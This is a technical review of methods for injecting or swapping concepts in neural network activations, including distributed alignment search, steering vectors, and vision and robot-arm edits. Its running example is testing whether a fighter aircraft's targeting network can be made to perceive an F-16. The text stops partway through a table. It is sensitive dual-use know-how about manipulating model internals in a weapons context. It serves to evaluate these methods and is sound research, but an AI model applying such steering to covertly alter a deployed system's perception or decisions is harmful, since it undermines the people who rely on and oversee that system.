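A swap copies part of an activation from another real run, whereas Othello edits push an activation towards a label. The engineer calculates the swap's expected output from a causal model, a simple algorithm with named intermediate variables that may describe how the network works. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with addition. In 17 + 25, the last digits add up to 12, so there is a one to carry into the tens column, but 30 + 47 has no carry. If an engineer copies only the carry from the second sum into the first, the network should answer 32 instead of 42.

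As an invented example, suppose a layer with two units stores the carry along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the last digit of the answer along (−0.8, 0.6), while the tens digits reach the output by another path.

| Sum | Carry | Last digit | Activation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 + 25 | 1 | 2 | (−1.0, 2.0) | 42 |
| 30 + 47 | 0 | 7 | (−5.6, 4.2) | 77 |

Swapping the whole layer from the second run into the first gives 37, because this replaces the last digit as well as the carry. Swapping only the first unit gives (−5.6, 2.0), which means a carry of −1.76 and a last digit of 5.68, values that no sum produces. Swapping only the part along (0.6, 0.8) gives (−1.6, 1.2). The carry is now 0, the last digit is still 2, and the answer is 32.

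In a real network the engineer doesn't know the direction. Distributed alignment search, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, finds it by trial and error:

1. Write down the causal model and choose a variable in it, such as the carry.
2. Choose a layer, start with a random rotation *R* of its activations, and reserve the first few rotated coordinates for the variable.
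3. Run the network on two inputs, swap only the reserved coordinates, rotate back and let the network finish.
4. Adjust *R* to make the output that the causal model predicts more probable, leaving the network's own weights alone.
5. Repeat with many pairs of inputs, then measure on new pairs how often the network gives the predicted output.

If *h* is the current activation, *s* the recorded one, and *D* a matrix that keeps the reserved coordinates and sets the others to zero, the swap is

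*h*′ = *R*⁻¹[(*I* − *D*)*Rh* + *DRs*]

When only one coordinate is reserved, this method is the single-direction swap from the start of this report. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version that also learns how many coordinates to reserve.

The original study found perfect matches for two simple relations, including whether two objects are equal. But a perfect match did not always mean that the network stored the relation itself. For entailment between words (whether one word implies another), the part of the activation that seemed to hold the relation could be split further into the identities of the words. An apparent "friendly aircraft" variable might likewise consist of separate representations of aircraft type and markings.

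The training step could make the F-16 test circular. If the engineer trains *R* to make the fighter hold fire, the search may well find a direction that does so regardless of what the network represents about F-16s. The engineer should instead train *R* to reproduce what the network does when a real F-16 appears in the same scene, even if that behavior is wrong.

### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

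Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark to measure whether a swap changes only what it should. Suppose a language model is completing "Paris is in the continent of", and an engineer swaps in the part of the activation for "Tokyo" that is supposed to hold the continent. The model should now answer "Asia". If the engineer makes the same swap while the model is completing "People in Paris speak", it should still answer "French". The first kind of success counts towards a score called Cause and the second towards one called Iso. The final score is their average:

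Disentangle = ½(Cause + Iso)

The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes. Huang and colleagues tested the language model Llama 2 7B, using only facts it already got right. They checked each method on entities it had not been fitted to, and separately on new sentence patterns.

| Method | New entities | New sentence patterns |
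|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Selected single units | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Distributed alignment search | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| The same, also trained to preserve other attributes | 60.1% | 65.6% |

A method that did nothing would score about 50%, because it would preserve every other attribute but fail to change the target one. The sparse autoencoder did no better than this baseline, and the best method beat it by only 10 to 16 points. But Huang and colleagues edited a single word position at one layer, so a search over several positions might do better.

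Some attributes were much harder to separate than others. No supervised method could change a city's country without affecting its language, or its latitude without affecting its longitude, but language and continent could be separated. Iso for the country attribute also varied with depth, rising from 0.5 to 0.8 between layers 8 and 16.

An engineer testing a fighter needs some attributes to change together. If an F-35 becomes an F-16, its expected speed and weapons should change too, but its distance and heading should stay the same. The engineer therefore has to decide beforehand which attributes depend on the aircraft type, then check that those change and the others don't.

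Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) uses expected outputs to make a finer distinction, between two closely related variables: the position of an answer and its letter. When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it might first find the position of the right answer and then look up the letter printed there. Suppose the right answer is first in the current question and third in the recorded one, and the two questions use different letters. Inserting the recorded position should make the model give the third letter of the current question, while inserting the recorded letter should make it give the letter from the recorded question.

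The table shows how often the output matched the causal model, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The first two variables come from a set of school science questions.

| Variable | Model | Distributed alignment search | Selected single units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter | Gemma 2 2B | 88% (94%) | 82% (99%) |
| Answer letter | Llama 3.1 8B | 88% (99%) | 85% (100%) |
| Answer position | Gemma 2 2B | 76% (88%) | 63% (80%) |
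| Answer position | Llama 3.1 8B | 74% (84%) | 69% (82%) |
| Carried one | Gemma 2 2B | 31% (35%) | 33% (43%) |
| Carried one | Llama 3.1 8B | 54% (65%) | 47% (58%) |

Selecting ordinary units at the best layer worked almost perfectly for the answer letter. Distributed alignment search was better on average, especially for the position. Sparse autoencoder features were no better than ordinary units overall.

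The carry is the more worrying case. Mueller and colleagues used only sums that the models solved correctly, so the models could do the arithmetic. We can't tell from a failed swap whether the search missed the carry or the models have no such variable because they don't add the way schoolchildren do. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with nonlinear components improved the results substantially in a later competition on the benchmark. But a flexible enough map can find a variable in a network that lacks it, as Sutter and colleagues proved, so the gains need checking against an untrained network.

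### Success through a dormant pathway

Swapping activations along a single direction can also give the expected output for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that copies its input *x* to its output. Its three hidden units have the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero. The input therefore reaches the output only through the third unit.

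Suppose an engineer records the hidden values for input 5 and swaps them into a run with input 1, but only along the direction halfway between the first two units. The swap adds 2 to each of these units, so the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for a real input of 5. The swap produced this output by using the variation in the disconnected unit to switch on the dormant one, but the engineer might wrongly conclude that this direction carries the input.

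Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in the language model GPT-2 Small. In a typical test sentence, Mary and John go to a shop, and then John gives something to someone. The model should complete the sentence with "Mary". It does this partly by representing whether the repeated name came first or second. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for this order, both in the hidden units of layer 8 and in the residual stream just after it. They then swapped in the opposite order along that direction, which should make the model answer "John". A 100% drop in preference for the correct name means that the model no longer favours it on average.

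| Part swapped | Drop in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden units of layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Best direction in those units | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping one direction within the hidden units weakened the correct answer a lot, but swapping all the hidden units slightly strengthened it. This is suspicious because the full swap includes everything in the partial one. Most of the effect also vanished after removing the disconnected part of the direction, which has no effect on anything later in the network. Such directions are easy to find here because the layer's 3,072 hidden units feed into only 768 numbers, leaving at least 2,304 disconnected dimensions. The direction in the residual stream passed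 the same check, and Makelov and colleagues regard it as a genuine representation of the order.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They think such directions reflect how distributed representations work. Real activations vary along disconnected directions too, so even a good direction will usually overlap with some of them. Their example is the third unit of the copying network. Without the disconnected part of its direction, the swap from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject this unit even though Makelov and colleagues accept it as genuine.

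The same arithmetic gives 2.6 for the dormant-pathway direction, which makes the bad direction look better than the good one. If the engineer rescales what is left to length one, both directions give 5. The check cannot distinguish the two directions in such a small network, although it gave very different results for them in GPT-2.

Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. They consider a 4% success rate a failure to find anything, and cite rates of about 85% in their own work on the language model Alpaca. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of a network often contribute to one signal, so a part can matter without changing many answers by itself. In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction probably won't work for any other pair, and that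 it may only copy the recorded answer.

The two groups agree about most of the measurements. In their own runs, Wu and colleagues changed about 70% of answers by intervening in the residual stream and 4% by intervening in the hidden units. For an engineer, what the effect is called matters less than whether an injected F-16 concept takes the same route through the network as one produced by real input. If swapping a whole layer has no effect but swapping one direction in it has a large effect, the injected concept probably takes a different route.

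### When a departure from natural states matters

Swapping coordinates between two natural activations can produce an unnatural one. Suppose all the natural activations for a concept lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this happens for some pairs of points unless the region is a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

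They also measured how far altered activations were from natural ones for three methods: steering with a difference of means, reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, and distributed alignment search. For each method, they calculated how far they would have to move the altered activations to make their distribution match the natural one. This distance was always larger than the distance between two samples of natural activations. The measurements are more useful to an engineer than Mishra and colleagues' theorem that steered states never exactly match natural ones, because they show the size of the gap.

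A gap is harmless if it doesn't affect the rest of the network. If the next layer multiplies activations by *W*, adding a vector δ with *W*δ = 0 doesn't change the result. A gap can also be harmless if later layers use only the sign of a value and the edit changes only its size.

It becomes misleading when it switches on something that real inputs leave off. Grant and colleagues give a small example with two classes, A and B. Each class has two possible activations:

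| Class | Activations |
|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| B | (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) |

The difference of means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the first B gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The next layer has a unit that adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two and replaces a negative result with zero. This unit outputs zero for all four natural activations and 0.5 for the altered one. The network now answers "A", as intended, but only because of this unit, which is inactive for every real A.

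The engineer might never notice, because the output is correct. Grant and colleagues then add a third class, C, and a number representing the context. While that number is below 0.75, the altered network still outputs "A". Between 0.75 and 1 it outputs "C", which no natural activation would cause in that range. If A stood for an F-16 and the context for its distance, an injection could pass every test at long range and still fail at short range.

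Grant and colleagues suggest measuring the gap and repeating each injection in varied contexts. An engineer can also list the later units that an injection activates and check whether real F-16s ever activate them. In Grant and colleagues' example, moving the altered activation back among the natural As turned the extra unit off, and the network no longer answered "A".

Grant and colleagues also trained distributed alignment search with an added penalty for the distance between each swapped activation and the average natural activation with the same values of the variables. In a small artificial task, this reduced the gap between swapped and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while the swaps stayed more than 99% accurate. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a light penalty also reduced the gap without reducing accuracy. Performance was worse with larger gaps when they moved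 the artificial swaps to new classes. They concede that a small gap can still activate a hidden pathway, and that they have no general method for telling harmful gaps from harmless ones.

### From board games to cameras

Each of Othello's 64 squares has three possible states, whereas aircraft move continuously and a camera captures them only in part. Brodjian and colleagues built Rayworld to be closer to the aircraft case. Two discs drift across a flat area, and the network receives each moment as a row of up to 128 pixels and learns to predict the next row. Moving a disc in the simulator shows exactly what the network should predict after an edit.

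A linear probe could read the positions and speeds of the discs fairly well, with a skill of 0.872. But when Brodjian and colleagues edited the activation so that the probe reported exactly the new position, the prediction hardly improved. This suggests that a probe's reading is not enough to confirm that an injection has taken effect. Overwriting the whole layer did work, with a score of +0.59. They think the two edits had different effects because the network never computes where the discs are, and instead shifts and refines the most recent image. The overwritten activation would then be a partly computed image of the next frame.

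Edits along the probe scored higher when the researchers replaced exact positions with a few categories and gave the network a coarser view, reaching +0.51 with a row of five pixels. Aircraft type is also a category, so it may be easier to inject than distance or heading. With a row of eight pixels, Brodjian and colleagues also changed the training so that the network had to fix its internal state before receiving the viewpoint for the next frame. The score for exact positions rose from +0.21 to +0.55, presumably because a half-finished picture was no longer enough to draw that frame. A fighter's network that has to use an aircraft's identity for several tasks might be easier to edit for the same reason, but nobody has tested this.

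Changing the rules was enough to make the edit fail in networks of the same size and design, so Othello-GPT's success does not establish that injection would work in a fighter's network or any other large network. Othello-GPT was also trained on 20 million random games, whereas a fighter's network may have been trained on few examples of F-16s, most of them in similar surroundings. Othello-GPT's success does show that distributed storage alone doesn't make reliable injection impossible.

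The check is also weaker in a large network. The rules of Othello determine the right answer for any altered board, even one that no game can reach. For a fighter, the engineer can only compare an injected F-16 with real pictures of F-16s, and has to assume that an injection that works in those scenes will also work in scenes for which there are no pictures. There may be no pictures of the J-30 to compare with.

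Most of these experiments also measured only the network's next output. Brodjian and colleagues made an edit last over several steps only by also rewriting the network's record of earlier steps. This limitation is a problem for a mock battle, but not for replaying a single decision.

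## Experiments that insert concepts into vision networks

An experiment with drawings of trains closely resembles the F-16 test. In *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network*, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite imagine a network that has labelled a picture as a freight train, and ask what it would have output if it had identified a passenger car instead of a freight wagon. They change the network's units rather than the picture because, they argue, the network might also misread a picture with a passenger car drawn in.

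The freight wagon is only their illustration. In the experiment, they used computer-drawn trains with a set of logical rules. A train is "type A" if it is a war train or an empty train, and any train with both a reinforced car and a passenger car is a war train. Their network outputs only whether a train is type A, with about 99% accuracy. Passenger cars and reinforced cars are therefore intermediate concepts, as aircraft type would be in a network that outputs only actions. If a picture shows a passenger car but no reinforced car, inserting "reinforced car" should change the output from no to yes.

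They insert a concept in four steps:

1. Run the network on 200 pictures with the concept and 200 without it, and record the value of every unit.
2. Score each unit by how well the two sets of values separate. If *p* and *q* are the two distributions, the score is 1 − ∫ min(*p*(*a*), *q*(*a*)) d*a*, which is 1 when they don't overlap and 0 when they are identical.
3. Select the highest-scoring units, adding more until they stop improving the result on pictures set aside for this purpose.
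4. Set each selected unit to its median value over the pictures with the concept, and let the network finish. To remove a concept, use the median over the pictures without it.

The table shows how often the output was what the rules require.

| Concept | Units changed | Inserted, output should change | Inserted, output should stay | Removed, output should change | Removed, output should stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
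| Empty train | 14 | 99.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.4% |
| Passenger car | 21 | 92.8% | 98.8% | 91.0% | 99.0% |
| Reinforced car | 18 | 99.8% | 99.0% | 92.0% | 99.4% |
| War train | 11 | 97.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% |

The network has about 2 million units, so these numbers are very small for a supposedly distributed representation. The drawings are simple, though, and most of the selected units were in the fully connected layers near the end. The method also needed only about 60 labelled pictures in total to reach a success rate above 90%.

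De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite could not find suitable units for concepts that have no bearing on whether a train is type A. The 20 best units averaged only 60% accuracy at detecting a long wagon, compared with 98% for a passenger car. A fighter's network that treats all friendly aircraft alike may likewise have no units that could be changed to insert the concept "F-16".

The lower scores for passenger cars are harder to interpret. The rules give the output of a correct network, so a wrong output could mean that the insertion failed or that the network doesn't follow the rules. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tested this by inserting one concept into the network and using a probe to read another. When they inserted "empty train" while the network processed 1,000 pictures of trains with passenger cars, the probe stopped detecting "passenger car" in 95.6% of cases. When they inserted "passenger car"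 for 1,000 pictures of empty trains, the probe stopped detecting "empty train" in only 2%. They conclude that the network never learned that a train with a passenger car isn't empty.

Another possible explanation is that the insertion was incomplete. The probe for "empty train" is about 99% accurate on real pictures, so it presumably outputs "not empty" for nearly every train that has a passenger car, but inserting a passenger car did not have that effect. The network may compute emptiness directly from the picture, through a path that the insertion did not change. If so, the result does not show a fault in the reasoning.

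The method did better at diagnosing perception faults, which Sparrow and colleagues wanted testers to be able to distinguish from other faults. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite collected images of type A trains that the network had wrongly rejected. When a probe indicated that the network had missed a reinforced car, inserting the missing concept corrected the output in 96.1% of cases. For passenger cars, the figure was 98.7%.

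However, an engineer should change step 3. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite choose the number of units by checking whether the network gives the output that the rules require, and doing so here would make the F-16 test circular. As with distributed alignment search, the engineer should instead compare the output with the network's own response to a real F-16.

### From drawings to photographs

The same method worked on a network that sorts photographs of German traffic signs into four kinds. Inserting or removing the concept of a black symbol or a black band changed the output in 91.4% to 98.3% of the cases where it should have. The black symbol took 148 units, perhaps because such symbols vary so much.

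A test on a dog breed was less successful. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite took MobileNetV2, a standard image classifier, and covered the faces of Rhodesian ridgebacks in its test photographs. Accuracy on the breed fell from 70% to 36%. Inserting "Rhodesian ridgeback face" into 109 units raised it to 64%. The insertion also corrected 48% of 329 uncensored ridgeback photographs that the network had misclassified. In both tests, the rest of the dog was still evidence for the correct breed, whereas the image would contradict the inserted concept if an engineer inserted an F-16 while the camera showed an F-35.

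*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) describes an insertion that did have to override what the picture showed. The method learns separate vectors for detecting and writing a concept, which avoids the mismatch in the earlier two-axis example. In a photograph that a network had classified as a driveway with 69% confidence, the researchers removed one concept from part of the scene and added another. One such edit changed the output to "apartment building" with 22% confidence, and another to "runway" with 57%. Removing a concept without adding one had no effect. Two edits to a single photograph are not enough to establish a success rate.

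### Choosing where to insert

Models that describe pictures in words make it easier to check what an insertion has done. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, inserted 150 everyday concepts, such as "airplane" and "pizza", into Gemma-3-27B. Its vision encoder turns a picture into 256 image tokens, each a vector. A step called the projector then passes them to a 62-layer language model, which processes them alongside the text of the question.

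To make a visual direction for a concept, the researchers averaged the image-token activations for a picture of the concept and subtracted the average over the pictures of all the concepts. They then showed the model a plain grey image, added the direction to every image token at one layer, and asked the model to name the main object in the picture.

| Where they added the visual direction | Size relative to the activation | Concept reported as seen |
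|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder, layer 26 | 1.0 | 43.3% |
| Projector output | 0.4 | 0.0% |
| Language model, layer 5 | 0.4 | 62.0% |
| Language model, layer 21 | 0.2 | 46.7% |

The insertion again had no effect at layers 29 and 37 of the language model. An experiment by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues suggests why. They replaced a photograph's image tokens with those of the grey image partway through the computation. When they did this by layer 15, the model's reports of injected thoughts were almost the same as when it was shown the grey image from the start. Layer 25 was too late, because the text positions had already received the relevant information from the picture. An object inserted at layer 29 is therefore in a part of the network that later steps no longer use.

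The failure at the projector output has no such explanation. Insertion worked before it, inside the encoder, and after it, from layer 5 onward. The insertions in the encoder were stronger, so a stronger one at the projector might have worked too. An engineer can't assume that insertion will work at every layer between two where it does, and has to test each one.

The source of the vector also matters. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues derived a direction from text about a concept and added it at the image tokens, but the model never reported the concept at any layer or strength they tried. So a written description of a J-30 probably couldn't substitute for missing photographs, at least in this model and with this method.

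They also showed the model 108 real photographs and inserted visual directions for objects that were not in them. With the insertion at layer 21, 87% of the model's captions mentioned the absent object, and none did without it. But when they asked the model whether the object was in the picture, the share of yes answers rose only from 7% to between 12% and 19%, and inserting unrelated or random directions had a similar effect. An inserted object can therefore strongly affect one output and barely affect another. If an engineer injected an F-16 and the network then mentioned one when describing the scene, the engineer would still not know whether the injection had affected the network's decision about whether to attack.

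Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues added visual directions at the image tokens of only one of their six models. In all six, they added text-derived directions while the model was writing its answer. LLaVA-1.5-7B reported the concept as visible in 48.7% of trials and Gemma in 22.7%, but InternVL3.5-8B and three Qwen models did so in 2% or less. These low rates don't show that the four models resist insertion, because the researchers had chosen the layer and strength at which to add the direction so that each model would report a thought, not an object.

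### Robots that see and act

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. It resembles a fighter's network more than an image classifier does, and it keeps receiving new camera images while an insertion is in place.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, made an early attempt to steer such models. They looked for units whose output vectors favour words like "fast" or "slow", and held groups of them at a fixed value. In simulation, "fast" groups moved the arm 27.73% further than "slow" ones on average. On a real arm, the "low" group produced the lowest paths, but the "high" group's paths looked the same as those without steering. For speed, they ran the real arm without steering and calculated what the steered movements would have been. The "slow"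 group reduced the calculated speed, but the "fast" group made little difference. They did not measure how often the robot completed its task in these tests.

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, got much stronger results with linear probes. At each step, their method makes the smallest change that brings the probe's output into a chosen range. The table gives the share of runs with the wanted behaviour, from 100 runs per method in simulation and 50 on hardware.

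| Setting | Wanted behaviour | No steering | Changed instruction | Method of Häon and colleagues | Probe steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Grasp a bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Hardware | Grasp a mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Hardware | Take the banana, not the fork | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Hardware | Take the glass bowl, not the plastic one | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

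The two perfect scores are weaker evidence for the F-16 test than they look, because Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted the probes to what the robot went on to do in its unsteered runs. The "banana" direction may therefore mean "about to take the banana", which is a decision rather than something the robot sees. Injecting it would then be like injecting the decision "hold fire". The grasping results also confirm that a probe is a poor check on an insertion. The method puts the probe's reading in the right range by design, yet about a quarter of the runs ended with the wrong grasp.

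*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) separates seeing from deciding more clearly. The researchers placed two objects, such as an apple and a banana, at opposite ends of a table, told the model MolmoAct2 to pick up one, and tried to redirect it to the other. They edited the word for the object at layer 3, the image tokens at layer 7, or the represented target position at layer 23. For the image edit, they copied selected dictionary features from a second scene in which the objects had swapped places. This should make the model perceive an apple where the camera shows a banana, much as the testers wanted a fighter to perceive a J-30 where there is an F-35.

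The researchers compared each edit with a swap of the full activation. The image edits reproduced 84.6% to 97.3% of the swap's effect on the arm's predicted movement, depending on the dictionary. This is the most direct evidence so far that an engineer can change what a network detects at a particular place in an image. But the comparison covered only the first predicted movement, which the robot did not carry out.

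For complete runs, they edited only the word. With an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the robot chose the substituted object in 53 of 60 trials and finished the task in 45. With a dictionary whose features each span three dimensions, it chose the substituted object every time and finished in 56 trials. Editing the word changes what the robot looks for but doesn't change what it sees. Keeping an image edit in place during a run would require tracking the object as it moves across the picture, and a mock battle would pose the same problem.

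Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) show in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* that an apparently successful swap of activations can mislead. They recorded a robot model's activations during one task and inserted them into the part that generates movements during another. In simulation, π0.5 followed the recorded task in 99.6% of cases, compared with 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5. On a real arm running π0.5, the swap worked in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, and the arm never switched tasks without it.

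The swap had copied the object's coordinates rather than the idea of the other task, such as "put the toy in the bowl". Grant, Zhao and Wang checked this by moving the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 runs the arm went to the old position, and it closed on nothing if that position was empty. An engineer who records an F-16 at one bearing and injects the recording while another aircraft is somewhere else could also mistake a copied position for the concept of an F-16, and would notice only by changing the position between the recording and the test.

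### Aircraft variants and other close classes

None of these experiments inserts an aircraft variant or a vehicle model. The dog breed comes closest, but the photographs in that experiment already showed the right breed. Most of the other concepts are broad. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also scored answers loosely, usually counting one as correct if its meaning was closer to the inserted concept than to any of the other 149. An insertion that conveyed only "some kind of jet" could pass as "airplane" but would be useless for telling an F-16 from an F-35.

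Similar classes are harder to insert because their patterns overlap. If two classes have patterns of length one with a dot product of *ρ*, the squared distance between the patterns is 2 − 2*ρ*. An engineer can estimate the difference between the patterns from *n* photographs of each class. In a layer with *d* units, each with standard deviation *σ*, the squared length of the error in this estimate is about 2*dσ*²/*n*. The closer the patterns are, the more photographs the engineer needs to keep the error small relative to the distance between them.

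Adding the F-16 direction without removing the F-35 also works less well. If the camera shows an F-35 and the engineer adds the F-16 direction at strength *α*, the F-16 reading exceeds the F-35 reading by

(*α* − 1)(1 − *ρ*)

The overlaps in this table are invented.

| Pair | Overlap *ρ* | Photographs needed, relative to unrelated objects | Strength needed for a lead of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated objects | 0 | 1 | 2 |
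| F-16 and F-35 | 0.6 | 2.5 times as many | 3.5 |
| Two variants of one airliner | 0.9 | 10 times as many | 11 |

At strength 11 the activation is severely unnatural, at about twelve times its normal length. Adding the F-16 direction and subtracting the F-35 direction avoids this however much the two directions overlap. But the engineer then depends entirely on the small difference between them. If runways appear in more of the F-16 photographs than the F-35 photographs, they distort a small difference more than a large one.

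The robot experiments are slightly encouraging. Apples and bananas are more alike than a computer mouse and a towel, but redirecting the robot between the two fruits was no harder. With the three-dimensional features, it finished the task in 90% of trials for both pairs. However, each pair had 20 trials, and the edits were to words. "Apple" and "banana" may be further apart as words than two grey jets are in the visual layers.

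Sharma's aircraft classifier would allow a more direct test. An engineer could insert "F-16" while the classifier processes an image of another fighter, then compare its scores for every aircraft family with the scores it gives real F-16s in similar scenes. A close match would not show whether the insertion also works in a network that was not trained to name aircraft.

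## How reliably injection works in language models

Researchers have tested injection on a much larger scale in language models than in vision networks, with 500 concepts in one comparison and up to 36 models in another. Most of the concepts are topics, habits or attitudes, and the output is text, so the success rates may not carry over to the concept of an F-16. But the experiments are large enough to distinguish an injection's average effect from the chance that it works in a particular case, and a test depends on that chance.

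### Building a steering vector from pairs of prompts

Contrastive activation addition, a standard way to make a steering vector, uses pairs of texts that differ only in the concept. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives the example of preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. The prompt offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, as options A and B. One copy ends with the letter of the immediate reward, and the other with the letter of the delayed one. The engineer runs the model on both copies, records the activation at the answer letter in one layer, and subtracts the second from the first. The average over *n* such pairs is the steering vector:

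*s* = (1/*n*) Σ (*h*ᵢ⁺ − *h*ᵢ⁻)

This is the difference of means computed from closely matched pairs, like the renderings of one scene with different aircraft suggested earlier. The engineer has to assign the answer letters at random, or the vector might only represent "answer B". Braun used 250 pairs for each of 36 behaviours in the language model Llama 2 7B Chat, and found that about 150 were enough to stabilise the vector's direction for most behaviours.

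The engineer then has to choose a layer, a position and a strength. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tried every layer on data set aside for choosing one. The best layer hardly varied between behaviours, so they used layer 13 of 32 in Llama 2 7B and layer 21 in Qwen 1.5 14B for every behaviour. They added the vector at the last token, from which the model predicts the next one, whereas some other methods add it at every token. They tried strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, with negative strengths meant to suppress the behaviour.

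Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, search layers and strengths together, trying every second layer across roughly the middle half of the network with whole-number strengths from −3 to 3. They discard any combination that changes the model's next-word probabilities too much on ordinary instructions, then keep the one that steers best on validation data. In the F-16 test, the engineer would again choose the combination by comparing its effect with the network's own response to real F-16s.

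### A comparison on 500 concepts

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen methods on 500 concepts in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of the language model Gemma 2. The concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, came from automatically generated labels for sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, a second language model responded to ordinary instructions with 72 replies that included the concept, and Gemma supplied 72 replies without it. Most of the methods learned the concept from these 144 texts.

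In the detection test, each method had to distinguish new texts that contained the concept from texts that didn't. Some of the texts without the concept were deliberately difficult because they used a related word in a different sense. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the steering test, each method had to make Gemma work the concept into its replies to ten new instructions. A language model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (*C*), following the instruction (*I*) and being fluent (*F*). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

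3 / (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*)

which is 0 if any of the three is 0. A fluent reply that never mentions the bridge scores 0, and so does one that mentions nothing else and ignores the instruction. For each representation method and concept, the researchers tried 14 strengths, picked the best one on five of the instructions, and scored it on the other five.

The main alternative to injection was prompting. A language model wrote a request to include the concept, and the researchers placed that request before the instruction. Each score in the table is an average over the layers tested.

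| Method | Detection | Steering, 2B model | Steering, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by how well it detects | 0.917 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
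| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Prompting beat every method that AxBench classes as representation steering. The closest was ReFT-r1, which AxBench introduced and which trains one vector to both detect and steer. LoReFT, which AxBench counts as fine-tuning, also edits activations, but more flexibly than by adding a vector. It matched prompting on the small model and fell well behind on the large one.

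Prompting can't replace injection, because a prompt is an input and injection is meant to bypass the input. But the prompting score shows that Gemma could write about these concepts while following instructions, so most of the gap between 0.24 and 1.07 is a failure of the steering rather than a limit of the model.

The linear probe is the clearest large-scale example of the difference between detecting a concept and steering with it, because it was about as good as any method at detection but one of the worst at steering. Choosing an autoencoder feature by how well it detected the concept raised the autoencoder's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered its steering score.

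The detection scores are also less impressive than they look. A classifier that only counted words, without using the model's activations, scored 0.914. Half of the texts in the basic test contained the concept, far more than in real use. When the researchers repeated the test with the concept in about 1% of texts, the F1 score for difference of means in layer 10 of the small model fell from 0.918 to 0.711. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found.

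### Methods reported to overtake prompting

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, report the first learned method to beat prompting consistently on AxBench. Ordinary steering takes one straight step, the same at every token. Their method, FLAS, trains a small network *u* to choose a step from the current activation, the time *t* and a written description *c* of the concept. It takes *N* steps in a row, with a total length that depends on a setting *T*:

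*h*ₖ₊₁ = *h*ₖ + (*T*/*N*) *u*(*h*ₖ, *t*ₖ, *c*)

If *u* always returned the same vector, FLAS would be ordinary steering with strength *T*. Taking one step instead of the usual three lowers its score on unseen concepts in the small model from 1.015 to 0.837. The table also includes HyperSteer, an earlier method that produces a single steering vector from a written description.

| Method | 2B, concepts seen in training | 2B, unseen concepts | 9B, concepts seen in training | 9B, unseen concepts |
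|---|---|---|---|---|
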